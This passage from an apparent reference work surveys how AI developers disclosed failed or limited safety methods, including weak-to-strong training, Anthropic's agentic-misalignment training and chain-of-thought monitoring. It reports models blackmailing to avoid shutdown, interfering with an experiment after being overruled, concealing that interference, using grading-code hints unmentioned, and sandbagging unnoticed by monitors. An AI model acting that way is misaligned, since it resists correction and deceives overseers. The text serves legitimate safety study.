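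Tests on new tasks are therefore more informative than the 0.97. Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods to checking mathematics and computer code, allowing themselves to adjust settings but not to redesign anything.

| Method | PGR on mathematics | PGR on code |
|---|---|---|
| Best on the chat task | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | 0.75 | Below 0 |

The best method still did about twice as well on code as the methods people had tuned. The second method made the student worse than its teacher on code. It depended heavily on the answers the student gave before any training, which were much less accurate for code than for mathematics.

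### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems it uses to train its commercial models. The model's score on a helpfulness test rose by half a point, which was within the noise.

Anthropic's two accounts differ on which method was tried on a production model. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, calls it the most effective one. The full report calls it "one of" the top performers and identifies it as a method with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. The full report is probably right because it is more specific. If so, nobody has reported a production-model test of the method that reached a PGR of 0.97.

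The method corrects the teacher's labels by combining them with the student's own opinion. In an invented example, the teacher prefers answer B and is right 60% of the time, while the untrained student gives answer A a 70% chance of being better. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is better is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.4}{0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.6} \approx 0.61,$$

so the method overrules the teacher. If the student gives A only a 52% chance, the result is about 0.42 and the teacher's label stands. A student with weak opinions hardly ever corrects its teacher.

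The problem with Sonnet 4 seems to have been that its preferences between the answers were too weak to change the labels much. Wen and colleagues suspected that they had measured these preferences badly, because they had only asked the model to name A or B in a single token, without letting it reason first. In its summary, Anthropic likewise suggests that the result might reflect the limits of an early trial, since the scoring was simple and the company had evaluated only one idea. But Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude tends to exploit peculiarities of the models and datasets it is given, so its methods may not work elsewhere.

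Both explanations fit the result. Suppose someone thinks methods found on small models are equally likely to transfer rarely or usually to large ones. If a crude trial would fail 90% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second, one failure should raise their confidence in the first from 50% to 64%. These figures are invented, but the shift is modest for any trial that could easily have failed for other reasons. The poor result on code adds some support for the first case, because that method also depended on what the student could do before training.

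The size of the effect is also uncertain, because Wen and colleagues don't report the gap between teacher and ceiling for Sonnet 4. Half a point would be a PGR of 0.25 if the gap were 2 points and 0.025 if it were 20, so the trial's result can't be compared directly with the PGR of 0.97.

The trial gives good reason not to assume that the April methods are ready for commercial models, but little reason to think that weak-to-strong training can't work on them. The Decoder, in the headline of *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, describes the results as having "vanished in production", which suggests a broader test than Anthropic ran. Anthropic's suggestion that better scoring might make the method work is also untested.

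### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Anthropic published a follow-up in which automated researchers had more success with a large model. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. For each behaviour, Claude tried to improve scores on several public benchmarks. According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the distance to a perfect score.

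The researchers took more precautions against overfitting than in April. They kept one benchmark for each behaviour hidden from Claude, and the leading method beat the untrained model on all ten. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly worked in simulated conversations designed to provoke the behaviour.

The comparison with people again favours Claude more than it should. On deception, Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85% of the gap and experienced researchers 20%. The researchers' figure is an average over proposals from six people, who couldn't test and revise their ideas. Claude's figure is an average of only the best method from each of several runs, one of which included more than 150 attempts. Anthropic puts Claude's advantage over the best human proposal at only 20%. Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison as direct.

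They also ran an experiment closer to the trial on Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the model scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released version. The score is probably somewhat inflated, because Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same audit.

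The follow-up doesn't overturn the April result. It concerned behaviours that an automated audit could grade, so Sonnet 5 did not have to learn from a weak teacher's labels. It also searched for a solution on the large model itself, whereas the April trial applied a method developed on small models to a large one. The contrast is consistent with Anthropic's view that methods tend to depend on the models used to find them, but too much else differed between the experiments to confirm it.

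The follow-up also has a null result. According to Anthropic's summary, the fixes did not degrade the models' general capabilities, because none of the selected methods caused a statistically significant drop on three standard tests. Yet scores on the instruction-following test fell for all ten behaviours, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Noise alone would be unlikely to lower all ten scores, even though some of the runs started from the same model. With 200 prompts, the check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that it "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged".

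## Safeguards in use whose limits developers admitted

Most of the failures described so far occurred in research, before anyone outside the company depended on the method. When a developer admits a fault in a safeguard already in use, it also has to decide what to do about it. OpenAI withdrew a tool for detecting AI-written text. Anthropic replaced its method of training Claude to avoid doing harm when acting on its own. Developers still monitor what their models write while reasoning, but they caution that this record is incomplete.

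### OpenAI's classifier for AI-written text

In January 2023, OpenAI released a free tool that judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), the company trained a language model on pairs of texts about the same topic, one written by a person and one by an AI. On a "challenge set" of English texts, the tool labelled 26% of the AI-written texts as "likely AI-written", but it also gave that label to 9% of the human-written ones.

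Suppose a teacher runs 100 essays through the tool, and an AI wrote 10 of them. At those rates, the average result would be:

| Writer | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.6 | 7.4 | 10 |
| Student | 8.1 | 81.9 | 90 |
| All essays | 10.7 | 89.3 | 100 |

A flag would raise the chance that an AI wrote the essay from 10% to only 24%, so about three in four flagged students would have done their own work. The absence of a flag would lower the chance to 8%. The tool would classify 84.5 of 100 essays correctly, while a teacher who assumed that every essay was genuine would be correct on 90. If an AI had written half the essays, 74% of the flags would be correct, but the tool would miss 37 of the 50 AI-written essays.

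The rates for real essays may have differed. OpenAI said that the tool was usually more reliable on longer texts and very unreliable on those under 1,000 characters. It did worse in languages other than English, and it could be extremely confident in a wrong answer about a text unlike its training data. Some texts, such as a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, give no clue to whether a person or an AI wrote them, because the correct text is always the same.

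OpenAI published all of this at launch, and the rates it reported were already poor enough to make trouble in a classroom predictable. It told users not to rely mainly on the tool when making decisions and asked for feedback on whether such imperfect tools were useful. On 20 July 2023, it withdrew the classifier because of its "low rate of accuracy" and said it was researching better ways to identify where a text came from. The notice gave no new measurements, so outsiders can't tell whether the tool did worse in use than in testing or whether the feedback had persuaded OpenAI that the original rates weren't good enough.

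### Claude's alignment training

Developers can easily withdraw a free-standing tool, but if they find their alignment training inadequate, they have to improve it because it is part of the model.

In 2025, Anthropic published experiments in which models from several developers faced fictional ethical dilemmas while working as *agents*, which use tools and act with little supervision. Some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Teaching Claude why*. The full post, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), describes how the company looked for the cause and changed its training.

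Anthropic did not know at first whether its training had encouraged this behaviour or merely failed to prevent it. The vast majority of the alignment data for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chats in which the model did not use tools as an agent. When Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of this training on a small model, the rate of harmful actions fell only slightly and levelled off early. This suggests that the alignment data did not cause the problem but did little to fix it, though one small run is limited evidence about larger models.

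Kutasov and colleagues concluded that when alignment training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned from its original training text. That text includes many science fiction stories about AI systems that turn on people. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This fits the explanation, since the alignment training had taught the model how Claude in particular behaves.

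### Refusals and reasons

The first remedy was to train on scenarios much like the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of situations in which an AI with a strong goal could achieve it unethically. The researchers kept about 10,000 responses in which the model declined to act unethically, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on them. The rate of harmful actions fell only from 22% to 15%.

They then generated responses to such scenarios with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about AI's role in the world. They removed the instructions before training, so the model saw only the responses, which were more likely to discuss ethics and values. This worked much better. The rates in the table are averages over three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

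| Data added to Claude Sonnet 4's training | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, with refusals | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, with refusals and reasons | About 29 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The figure for the advice data is an inference. Kutasov and colleagues put it at zero in their introduction, but they also report that omitting one step in preparing the data raised the rate to 19%, which they call a 19-fold difference. That implies a rate of about 1% when the step is included.

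Anthropic interprets the difference to mean that a model learns more from the reasons for good behaviour than from the behaviour alone. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference, because cutting each dataset to 8,000 conversations gave similar results. However, some of the improvement may have come from other differences in the responses, since the most effective instructions also told the model to be transparent, follow established rules and leave final decisions to people.

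Three million tokens of advice on ethical dilemmas barely helped unless Claude first rewrote each response to fit its *constitution*, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should think and behave. The quality of the responses clearly matters, but the experiments don't isolate which aspect of their quality made the difference.

Another drawback of training on test-like scenarios was that it lowered the test score without improving the results of a broader automated audit that Anthropic had kept separate from the training. Kutasov and colleagues called such training risky because it can "reduce our ability to detect misalignment" while leaving most of the misalignment in place.

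This admission concerned Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the only commercial models Anthropic had trained on scenarios of this kind. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The steering experiments had already suggested that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in tests partly because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic reports in its summary that every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onward has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. For Haiku 4.5, that score is weak evidence of good behaviour because the model was trained on similar scenarios.

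### The new training

From Opus 4.5 onwards, Anthropic relied on data that looked less like the blackmail test. In the advice data, a user has the dilemma and Claude only gives advice, whereas in the test the AI has the dilemma and must act on it. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants automated defences to act with less human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, suggests ways to speed up the approvals and leaves the decision to the people responsible. An improvement that carries over from the advice data to the blackmail test is more likely to carry over to untested situations.

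Anthropic also trained models on invented documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. These texts resemble ordinary internet text rather than conversations, and are meant to change how the model predicts an AI will behave before it is trained to chat. With a large set of them, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. This drop isn't directly comparable with the one from 22% to about 1%, which is an average over three tests.

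The third change was to the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. Anthropic added tool descriptions to tasks that had been plain chats, even though the tools were of no use for them, and varied the background instructions more. The model then improved faster on the tests, by a small but significant margin. In experiments on a small model, the benefits of the documents and better conversations lasted through reinforcement learning.

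Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why documents teach models the constitution better than chats do. They don't claim their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit badly designed rewards, and they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover.

Later research found some behaviour of that sort. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, credited Anthropic with substantial progress on the original blackmail test and then looked for failures in new simulations. In one, an AI agent at a fictional laboratory had objected to an experiment, and its team had overruled it. Five Claude models, all with the new training, interfered with the experiment without permission in 39 of 100 runs, ranging from 2 of 20 for Opus 4.7 to 13 of 20 for Opus 4.6. The Claude models always told the team what they had done, whereas Gemini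 3.1 Pro concealed its interference in 11 of 20 runs.

These rates don't predict how often models act this way in real use, because Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produce failures and refined this one partly on Opus 4.5. They also didn't test an older Claude model, so the experiment can't show whether the new training helped. It does show that a model with a perfect score on the blackmail test can still take other unauthorised actions.

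### Hints that models use but don't mention

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A person or another model can read it for signs of trouble, as Google DeepMind's team did when Gemini disabled a shutdown script. But this monitoring works only if the chain of thought includes what influenced the model.

Anthropic measured how often it does, and published the results in 2025 in Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*. Nobody can read a model's real reasons directly, so the researchers set up cases in which they could infer them. They asked Claude a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a clue pointing to a particular answer. If Claude chose C the first time and switched to A when the prompt said that a Stanford professor favoured A, the clue had probably caused the switch. They kept only such cases and checked whether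 the written reasoning gave the clue as a cause:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{switches for which the reasoning credits the clue}}{\text{all switches to the answer in the clue}}.$$

If a clue changes 40 answers and the reasoning includes the clue as a basis for the answer in 12 of those cases, the score is 0.30. The questions came from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and GPQA, a harder set.

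| Clue | Score on MMLU | Score on GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| A person suggests the answer | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| The model apparently gave the answer earlier | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| A visual pattern marks the right answers in examples | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| The answer appears in the question's metadata | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| The answer appears in the code that grades the question | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| A message offers the answer from unauthorised access | 0.52 | 0.42 |
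| Average | 0.30 | 0.19 |

The fifth and sixth clues matter most for safety because using either could be a sign of misconduct. When Claude took its answer from the grading code, it essentially never said so in its reasoning. Anthropic concluded that a safety argument that relied only on monitoring what models write could be insufficient.

The result also affects how to interpret another finding in the same document, that classifiers Anthropic used to examine Claude's reasoning on 9,833 prompts found signs of deception in 0.37% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that this analysis depends on the reasoning being faithful. The low rate is therefore good evidence about what Claude wrote, but weaker evidence about why it answered as it did.

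The test may understate how well monitoring works in real use. A model can copy an answer from a hint without any reasoning, whereas a complicated plan may be difficult to carry out without writing some of it down. Anthropic noted that it had tried only a few types of hint and problem. It also stressed that not mentioning a hint doesn't make a model deceptive, since people often give incomplete accounts of their reasoning too.

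Anthropic later reported that even this imperfect test had stopped working. Its system cards for newer models stated that the models seldom used the hints, in some settings "essentially not at all", and that the company had no good replacement for the test. Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, noticed that this report was mistaken. For *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* (2026), an automated research system at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reran the test on thirty models under a person's direction. Every Claude model tested still followed hints, though newer ones did so less often than older ones, especially when the hint was wrong.

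All thirty models were more likely to acknowledge a wrong hint than a correct one, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. The gap fell to 19 points after excluding questions that a model could sometimes answer correctly without help, because the hint may not have caused the switch in those cases. A monitor may therefore do better when a hint misleads the model than the average score suggests.

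This evidence is also limited because the scores depended heavily on which model judged the reasoning, and several newer models show only a summary of what they wrote. The rerun also failed to reproduce earlier figures for one model, DeepSeek-R1. The person who directed it was about 85% confident in the basic conclusions. Still, the rerun gives good reason to think that Anthropic gave up on its own test too early, and that developers' reports of failed methods need as much checking as their claims of success.

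### Monitoring as one layer

Anthropic warned in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card that training on human feedback could lead models to hide undesirable reasoning, even if the training scores only their final answers. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that GPT-6 Astra had lower monitorability than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a monitor could less reliably detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. GPT-6 Astra's system card called the decrease "substantial", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

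Developers still use chain-of-thought monitoring because they think an imperfect monitor is worth having. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) made this case in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, before Astra existed. Their group included researchers from several developers, among them Neel Nanda and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They acknowledged that monitoring misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile, and recommended using it alongside other safety methods. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki's company was now reporting the kind of decline that the paper had asked developers to disclose.

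OpenAI similarly regards alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional one. It extended monitoring to all external use of Astra that involves tools. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes several layers of protection that should make the company less dependent on any one of them.

Adding another safeguard helps only if it catches dangerous actions that the others miss. Suppose restrictions on a model's access stop 90% of dangerous actions, and a monitor would catch 60% of all dangerous actions. If the two fail independently, 4% get through. If the monitor misses every action that gets past the restrictions, 10% get through, the same as without the monitor. Layering safeguards is therefore a reasonable case for keeping a weak monitor, but it doesn't establish how much protection the monitor provides.

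Weaker monitoring can also make other evidence harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents this as a sign of better alignment, and its other alignment tests support that interpretation. But if the system that raised the flags relied on written reasoning, Astra may have received fewer flags partly because the system missed more of its misbehaviour.

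Models' written reasoning may continue to become harder to monitor. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied different stages of training and concluded from imperfect proxies that monitoring will get harder as models grow more capable. OpenAI has since reported a further decline in monitorability on some tests for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The company still aims to preserve monitoring of written reasoning, but it also wants ways to audit models that don't depend on what they write.

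## How often such disclosures appear

Outsiders can't measure how often safety research at the three companies fails, because they see only what the teams publish, and no developer publishes a list of the projects it has started. Some of the work OpenAI now shares on its alignment blog would otherwise have gone unpublished. Outsiders don't know how much earlier work was never published or how it turned out.

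### What a publication filter does

Suppose a team runs 20 projects, of which 12 fail. It publishes each success with a probability of 0.9 and each failure with a probability of 0.1. On average, it will publish 7.2 successes (8 × 0.9) and 1.2 failures (12 × 0.1). Only about 14% of its published results will be negative, although 60% of its projects failed.

A reader who sees the 14% can't work back to the 60% without knowing how strong the filter was:

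$$\frac{\text{published failures}}{\text{published successes}} = \frac{\text{failures}}{\text{successes}} \times \frac{\text{chance of publishing a failure}}{\text{chance of publishing a success}}.$$

In the example, this ratio is 1.5 × 1/9, or one failure for every six successes. A team that published everything and failed in one project out of seven would leave the same record.

Researchers have measured publication bias in a few fields where they could also find the unpublished studies. In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits followed 221 survey experiments that an American programme ran for social scientists between 2002 and 2012. Every experiment had passed peer review before it ran, so poor quality alone does not explain why some went unpublished. In 22% of the experiments, most or all of the hypotheses failed. The researchers published about 60%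 of the strong results but only 20% of these null results, which therefore made up less than 10% of the published articles. A study cited in *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* found that 98% of positive results from antidepressant trials were published, compared with 48% of negative ones.

Both filters are weaker than the invented one, as the table shows for the same 20 projects.

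| Filter | Successes published | Failures published | Negative share of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 10% | 14% |
| Social science experiments | About 60% | 20% | About 33% |
| Antidepressant trials | 98% | 48% | 42% |

In the social sciences, null results went unpublished mainly because researchers didn't write them up. They never wrote up 65% of the null results, and among the experiments they did write up, the outcome made no significant difference to publication. AI developers' teams can post on their own sites without an editor's approval, but if most of the filtering happens before anyone writes a draft, this will only partly remove it. Two researchers also told Franco and colleagues that their experiments "didn't work out" and that they later published support for their original hypotheses, using smaller samples of people who were easy to recruit.

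None of these percentages carries over directly to AI safety. A survey experiment or drug trial tests a hypothesis chosen beforehand and then ends, but a safety team can keep adjusting a method for months or gradually lose interest in it, so there may be no clear point at which the project failed. Failure rates also differ enormously between fields. More than 90% of drug candidates that enter clinical trials are never approved (Lee, 2026, *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*), and nobody has a comparable figure for safety methods.

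### The cases so far

The table classifies 23 cases from this reference by their main disclosure. The reference includes them because a developer disclosed something unfavourable, so the table can show what kinds of disclosure exist but not how common they are.

| Date | Developer | Method | Class | What the team decided | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2020 | OpenAI | Debate | Admitted limit | Favoured theory or machine learning experiments over more human debates | Forum post |
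| Jan 2023 | OpenAI | Classifier for AI-written text | Admitted limit | Withdrew it in July 2023 | Company website |
| 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4's explanations of neurons | Admitted limit | Released them for others to improve | Paper |
| 2023 | Google DeepMind | Circuit analysis of Chinchilla | Admitted limit | Urged others to automate the work | Paper |
| Nov 2023 | Anthropic | Debate | Admitted limit | Announced no cut | Forum post |
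| Dec 2023 | Google DeepMind | Reverse-engineering of factual recall | Negative result and deprioritisation | Gave up after six or seven months | Forum posts |
| Dec 2023 | Google DeepMind | Contrast-consistent search | Negative result | Announced no cut | Paper |
| Dec 2023 | OpenAI | Weak-to-strong training | Admitted limit | Announced no cut | Paper |
| Jan 2024 | Anthropic | Safety training against sleeper agents | Negative result | Went on to test probes | Paper |
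| Apr 2024 | Google DeepMind | Anthropic's technique for training SAEs | Negative result | Kept the older technique | Forum post |
| 2024 | Google DeepMind | Debate without hidden texts | Negative result | Continued | Paper |
| 2024 | Google DeepMind | Science of deep learning | Deprioritisation | Stopped investing more | Team summary |
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic | Steering with SAE latents | Admitted limit | Listed further tests to run | Company website |
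| 2025 | Google DeepMind | Steering Gemini with BiDPO | Negative result and deprioritisation | Ended the project | Forum post |
| 2025 | Anthropic | Monitoring of written reasoning | Admitted limit | Warned against relying on it alone | System card |
| Mar 2025 | Google DeepMind | SAEs | Negative result and deprioritisation | Cut fundamental research, kept SAEs as a tool | Forum post |
| Dec 2025 | Google DeepMind | Complete reverse-engineering | Deprioritisation | Dropped it as the main goal | Forum post |
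| By 2026 | Anthropic | Hint test for written reasoning | Admitted limit | Reported having no good replacement | System cards |
| Mar 2026 | Anthropic, with others | Training and probing without labels | Negative result | Announced no cut | Team blog |
| Apr 2026 | Anthropic | Weak-to-strong method on Claude Sonnet 4 | Negative result | Continued automated research | Team blog |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Training on refusals in test-like scenarios | Negative result | Switched to other data | Team blog |
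| Jul 2026 | Google DeepMind | Honeypot evaluations | Admitted limit | Kept using them | Team summary |
| Sep 2026 | OpenAI | Monitoring of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning | Admitted limit | Extended monitoring | System card and safety overview |

Only three of the 23 cases combine a negative result with an announced cut in work: factual recall, BiDPO and SAEs. All three come from Google DeepMind, as do the other two deprioritisations. One case each from OpenAI and Anthropic comes close. OpenAI withdrew its text classifier because it was inaccurate, but said it was still researching the problem. Anthropic stopped depending on refusals as training data, but replaced them with better data for the same purpose.

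Google DeepMind's lead may have more to do with a few people than with the company, because its interpretability team accounts for three of the five deprioritisations. None of the five appeared in a research paper or a system card, so someone who read only those would find no sign that the developers had ever cut back a line of safety research.

All five of OpenAI's cases are admitted limits. This does not show that OpenAI conceals its abandoned projects, because a developer with few entries may have published less safety research. That is hard to check because the developers publish in different places. Finke, in *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, on all subjects. He acknowledged that a paper on an index is not equivalent to a post on a company's front page, and a commenter noted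 that he had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog. Google DeepMind's alignment team also has a blog, but according to a comment on *Announcing OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog*, it mostly presents finished papers to a general audience. Seven of the ten Google DeepMind cases in the table come from forum posts and team summaries.

Most of the negative results concern methods that already existed. Contrast-consistent search, BiDPO and the SAE training technique of April 2024 came from other groups. Karl and colleagues argue that, in machine learning generally, it is easier to publish a paper showing that an established method does worse than expected than one proposing a new method that fails. If safety research is similar, the failures most likely to be missing from the table are new ideas that never worked well enough to become known outside the team.

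The totals also depend on what counts as one case. Google DeepMind's interpretability update of April 2024 has one row, for a technique meant to reduce the number of SAE latents that never activate. At least two other reports in the update were also partly negative. The team tried to test SAEs on small artificial models whose workings were known, but ran into so many difficulties that it came to doubt the approach. It also tried several of Anthropic's suggestions for improving SAEs and adopted only one, a change to a training setting that sometimes helped and sometimes made no difference. Counting these reports separately would add two negative results to Google DeepMind's total.

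Lee proposes sorting negative results into failures of method (such as too small a sample), sound experiments that found no effect, and cases where nobody can tell which happened. The trial on Claude Sonnet 4 belongs in the third category because the scoring may have been too crude to show a benefit. The table gives that trial the same weight as Google DeepMind's much more thorough work on steering Gemini.

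### A count from one complete list

Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists all its posts with a short summary of each, so the list can serve as a rough denominator for estimating how often such disclosures appear. On 9 August 2026 it had 56 entries dated January 2025 or later. The classification in the next table was made for this reference, using only the titles and summaries.

| Class | Entries |
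|---|---|
| Negative result | 0 |
| Deprioritisation | 0 |
| Admitted limit | 4 |
| Borderline | 4 |
| Other findings, methods and tools | 41 |
| Notices, re-releases and essays | 7 |

The four admitted limits are fairly clear from their summaries:

- *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* casts doubt on whether monitoring written reasoning is enough to catch safety problems reliably.
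- *Believe It or Not* found that training a model on invented documents sometimes fails to implant a genuine belief.
- *Automated Researchers Can Subtly Sandbag* found that models could deliberately do poor research without simple monitors noticing.
- *SLEIGHT-Bench* collects transcripts that exploit the blind spots of AI monitors.

The borderline entries could reasonably be counted or left out. The summary of *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes*, a study of methods that need few or no reliable labels, mentions a stress test but doesn't give the outcome. *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* examines when an attacker could plant a weakness that testing would miss, but its summary doesn't give an answer either. *Stress-testing model specs* found thousands of contradictions and ambiguities in the documents that set out how models should behave, which are flaws in the documents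 more than in a method. *Subliminal Learning* found that training on a misaligned model's harmless-looking reasoning can make another model misaligned. This counts against screening such data by reading it, but the summary doesn't mention screening.

*Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models* has a title that is misleading in the other direction. It sounds like a negative result, but the training was an attempt to get models past a monitor, so its failure means the safeguard worked.

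Without the seven notices, re-releases and essays, the admitted limits are 4 of 49 entries, or 8%. With the borderline entries they are 16%.

The posts themselves show that the count of zero negative results is wrong. All three of Anthropic's negative results from 2026 in the table of cases come from posts on this list, but none of the three summaries mentions the failure. For example, the summary of *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* describes AI agents that "outperform human researchers" but omits the trial on Claude Sonnet 4. A count based on summaries will therefore tend to miss failures within largely successful projects.

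The list is also an incomplete record of Anthropic's safety research. It goes back to 2022 but omits the company's 2023 update on debate and its 2024 experiments on steering. The 8% therefore applies only to one blog over 19 months and cannot be used to estimate a rate for Anthropic as a whole, let alone for OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

### Surveys of developers' papers

The published surveys don't supply the missing rate, because they sort research by topic or influence. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, found 80 relevant papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. They assigned each to a single category, mostly from its title and abstract. Papers on improving human feedback made up 39% of the total, mechanistic interpretability 24% and robustness 13%. (Robustness here means how well a model behaves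 on unusual or hostile inputs.)

The table of 23 cases has no separate row for robustness. Delaney and colleagues note that some robustness research is safer left unpublished, so the table may understate how often its methods fail. Their survey covers only papers, which would exclude every deprioritisation in the table. Errors in their code also wrongly excluded some relevant papers, and they had to issue a corrected version.

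*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) measures influence instead. It found that each of the three developers had far more citations for work on safety and reliability than any major American university it tracked. Their unpublished failures matter more because so many other researchers build on their published work, but citation counts don't help to estimate how many such failures there are.

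### Registered reports in psychology

In psychology, some studies are published as *registered reports*. A journal reviews the plan of the study and decides whether to publish it before anyone knows the outcome, so researchers can't withhold the result. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary articles and found that the first hypothesis succeeded in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary articles.

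Some of the registered reports repeated earlier experiments. These replications might fail more often if researchers choose to repeat findings they distrust. But when Scheel and colleagues left out direct replications, the share of registered reports with positive results rose only to 50%.

Unpublished studies probably do not explain the whole gap. Under the filter formula, if the true success rate were 44%, psychologists would have to publish positive results about 30 times as readily as negative ones to produce a literature that is 96% positive. In the survey experiments, the ratio was about three. Some of the gap probably arises within the studies, for instance when researchers try several analyses and report the one that worked. Researchers may also choose the registered format for riskier hypotheses.

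Other comparisons have found smaller gaps. *Preregistration in practice* cites one in which 64% of results were positive in preregistered publications and 79% in others, and another in which the figures were 48% and 66%. Preregistration means recording the plan in advance, often without a journal's promise to publish. That promise may therefore matter a good deal, although these studies also sampled different articles.

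AI safety teams seldom do either. According to Karl and colleagues, preregistration has not caught on in machine learning, partly because the field moves fast and researchers want to be able to change their plans. OpenAI's debate team, which decided beforehand what would count as a negative result, is an exception among the 23 cases. The psychology figures suggest that ordinary publication can hide a great many failures, but they can't show how many it hides in AI safety, where a typical project is an attempt to build something rather than a test of one hypothesis.

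### Failures published as successes

A failed method can also be published as a success. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed research on using machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow faster than standard numerical methods. Of 82 articles, 76 claimed to beat a standard method, four reported doing worse, and two had similar or varied results.

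McGreivy and Hakim checked whether each of the 76 articles made a fair comparison. Timing a very accurate standard solver against a less accurate neural network is unfair, because the solver could run faster at lower accuracy. Using an inefficient solver when a much faster one exists is also unfair. By these two rules, 60 of the articles used a weak baseline. The articles with fair comparisons tended to claim smaller improvements.

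They then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method performed better in seven. Those seven articles are in effect negative results, but anyone counting outcomes from the abstracts would have recorded them as positive.

Weak baselines can also inflate results in safety research, as when better baselines removed much of the apparent advantage of SAE probes. But the 79% rate of weak baselines is specific to a field with decades of well-tested solvers and an obvious measure of success. Many safety methods have no agreed baseline, so nobody could yet run the same check on the developers' published successes.

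## What made disclosure possible

Researchers rarely explain why they were willing, or allowed, to publish a failure, so outsiders have to infer the reasons from the cases. Several conditions plausibly made disclosure easier, but all of them have exceptions.

### Short write-ups

Smith and colleagues described their post on SAEs as a list of snippets that weren't a good fit for a paper. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had used this format since April 2024, when it said that Anthropic's monthly updates had inspired it. Two reports in the team's first collection tested suggestions from Anthropic's January and February updates. Anthropic had informally proposed a training technique, and within about three months Google DeepMind informally reported that it did worse than the old one, a result so small that few people would write a paper about it.

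Informal posts also put less at risk. The team said its reports weren't polished research on which it would stake its reputation.

Sorting the 23 cases in the earlier table by venue suggests that the format matters for disclosure. Three cases are counted twice, as both a negative result and a deprioritisation, so the counts add up to 26.

| Venue | Negative results | Deprioritisations | Admitted limits |
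|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts, team blogs and team summaries | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Papers | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| System cards and company websites | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Each of the three papers with negative results also made another contribution. The paper on contrast-consistent search contained proofs, the one on sleeper agents demonstrated a danger, and the one on debate found that debate worked better than a single adviser. A negative result on its own probably needs a less formal venue.

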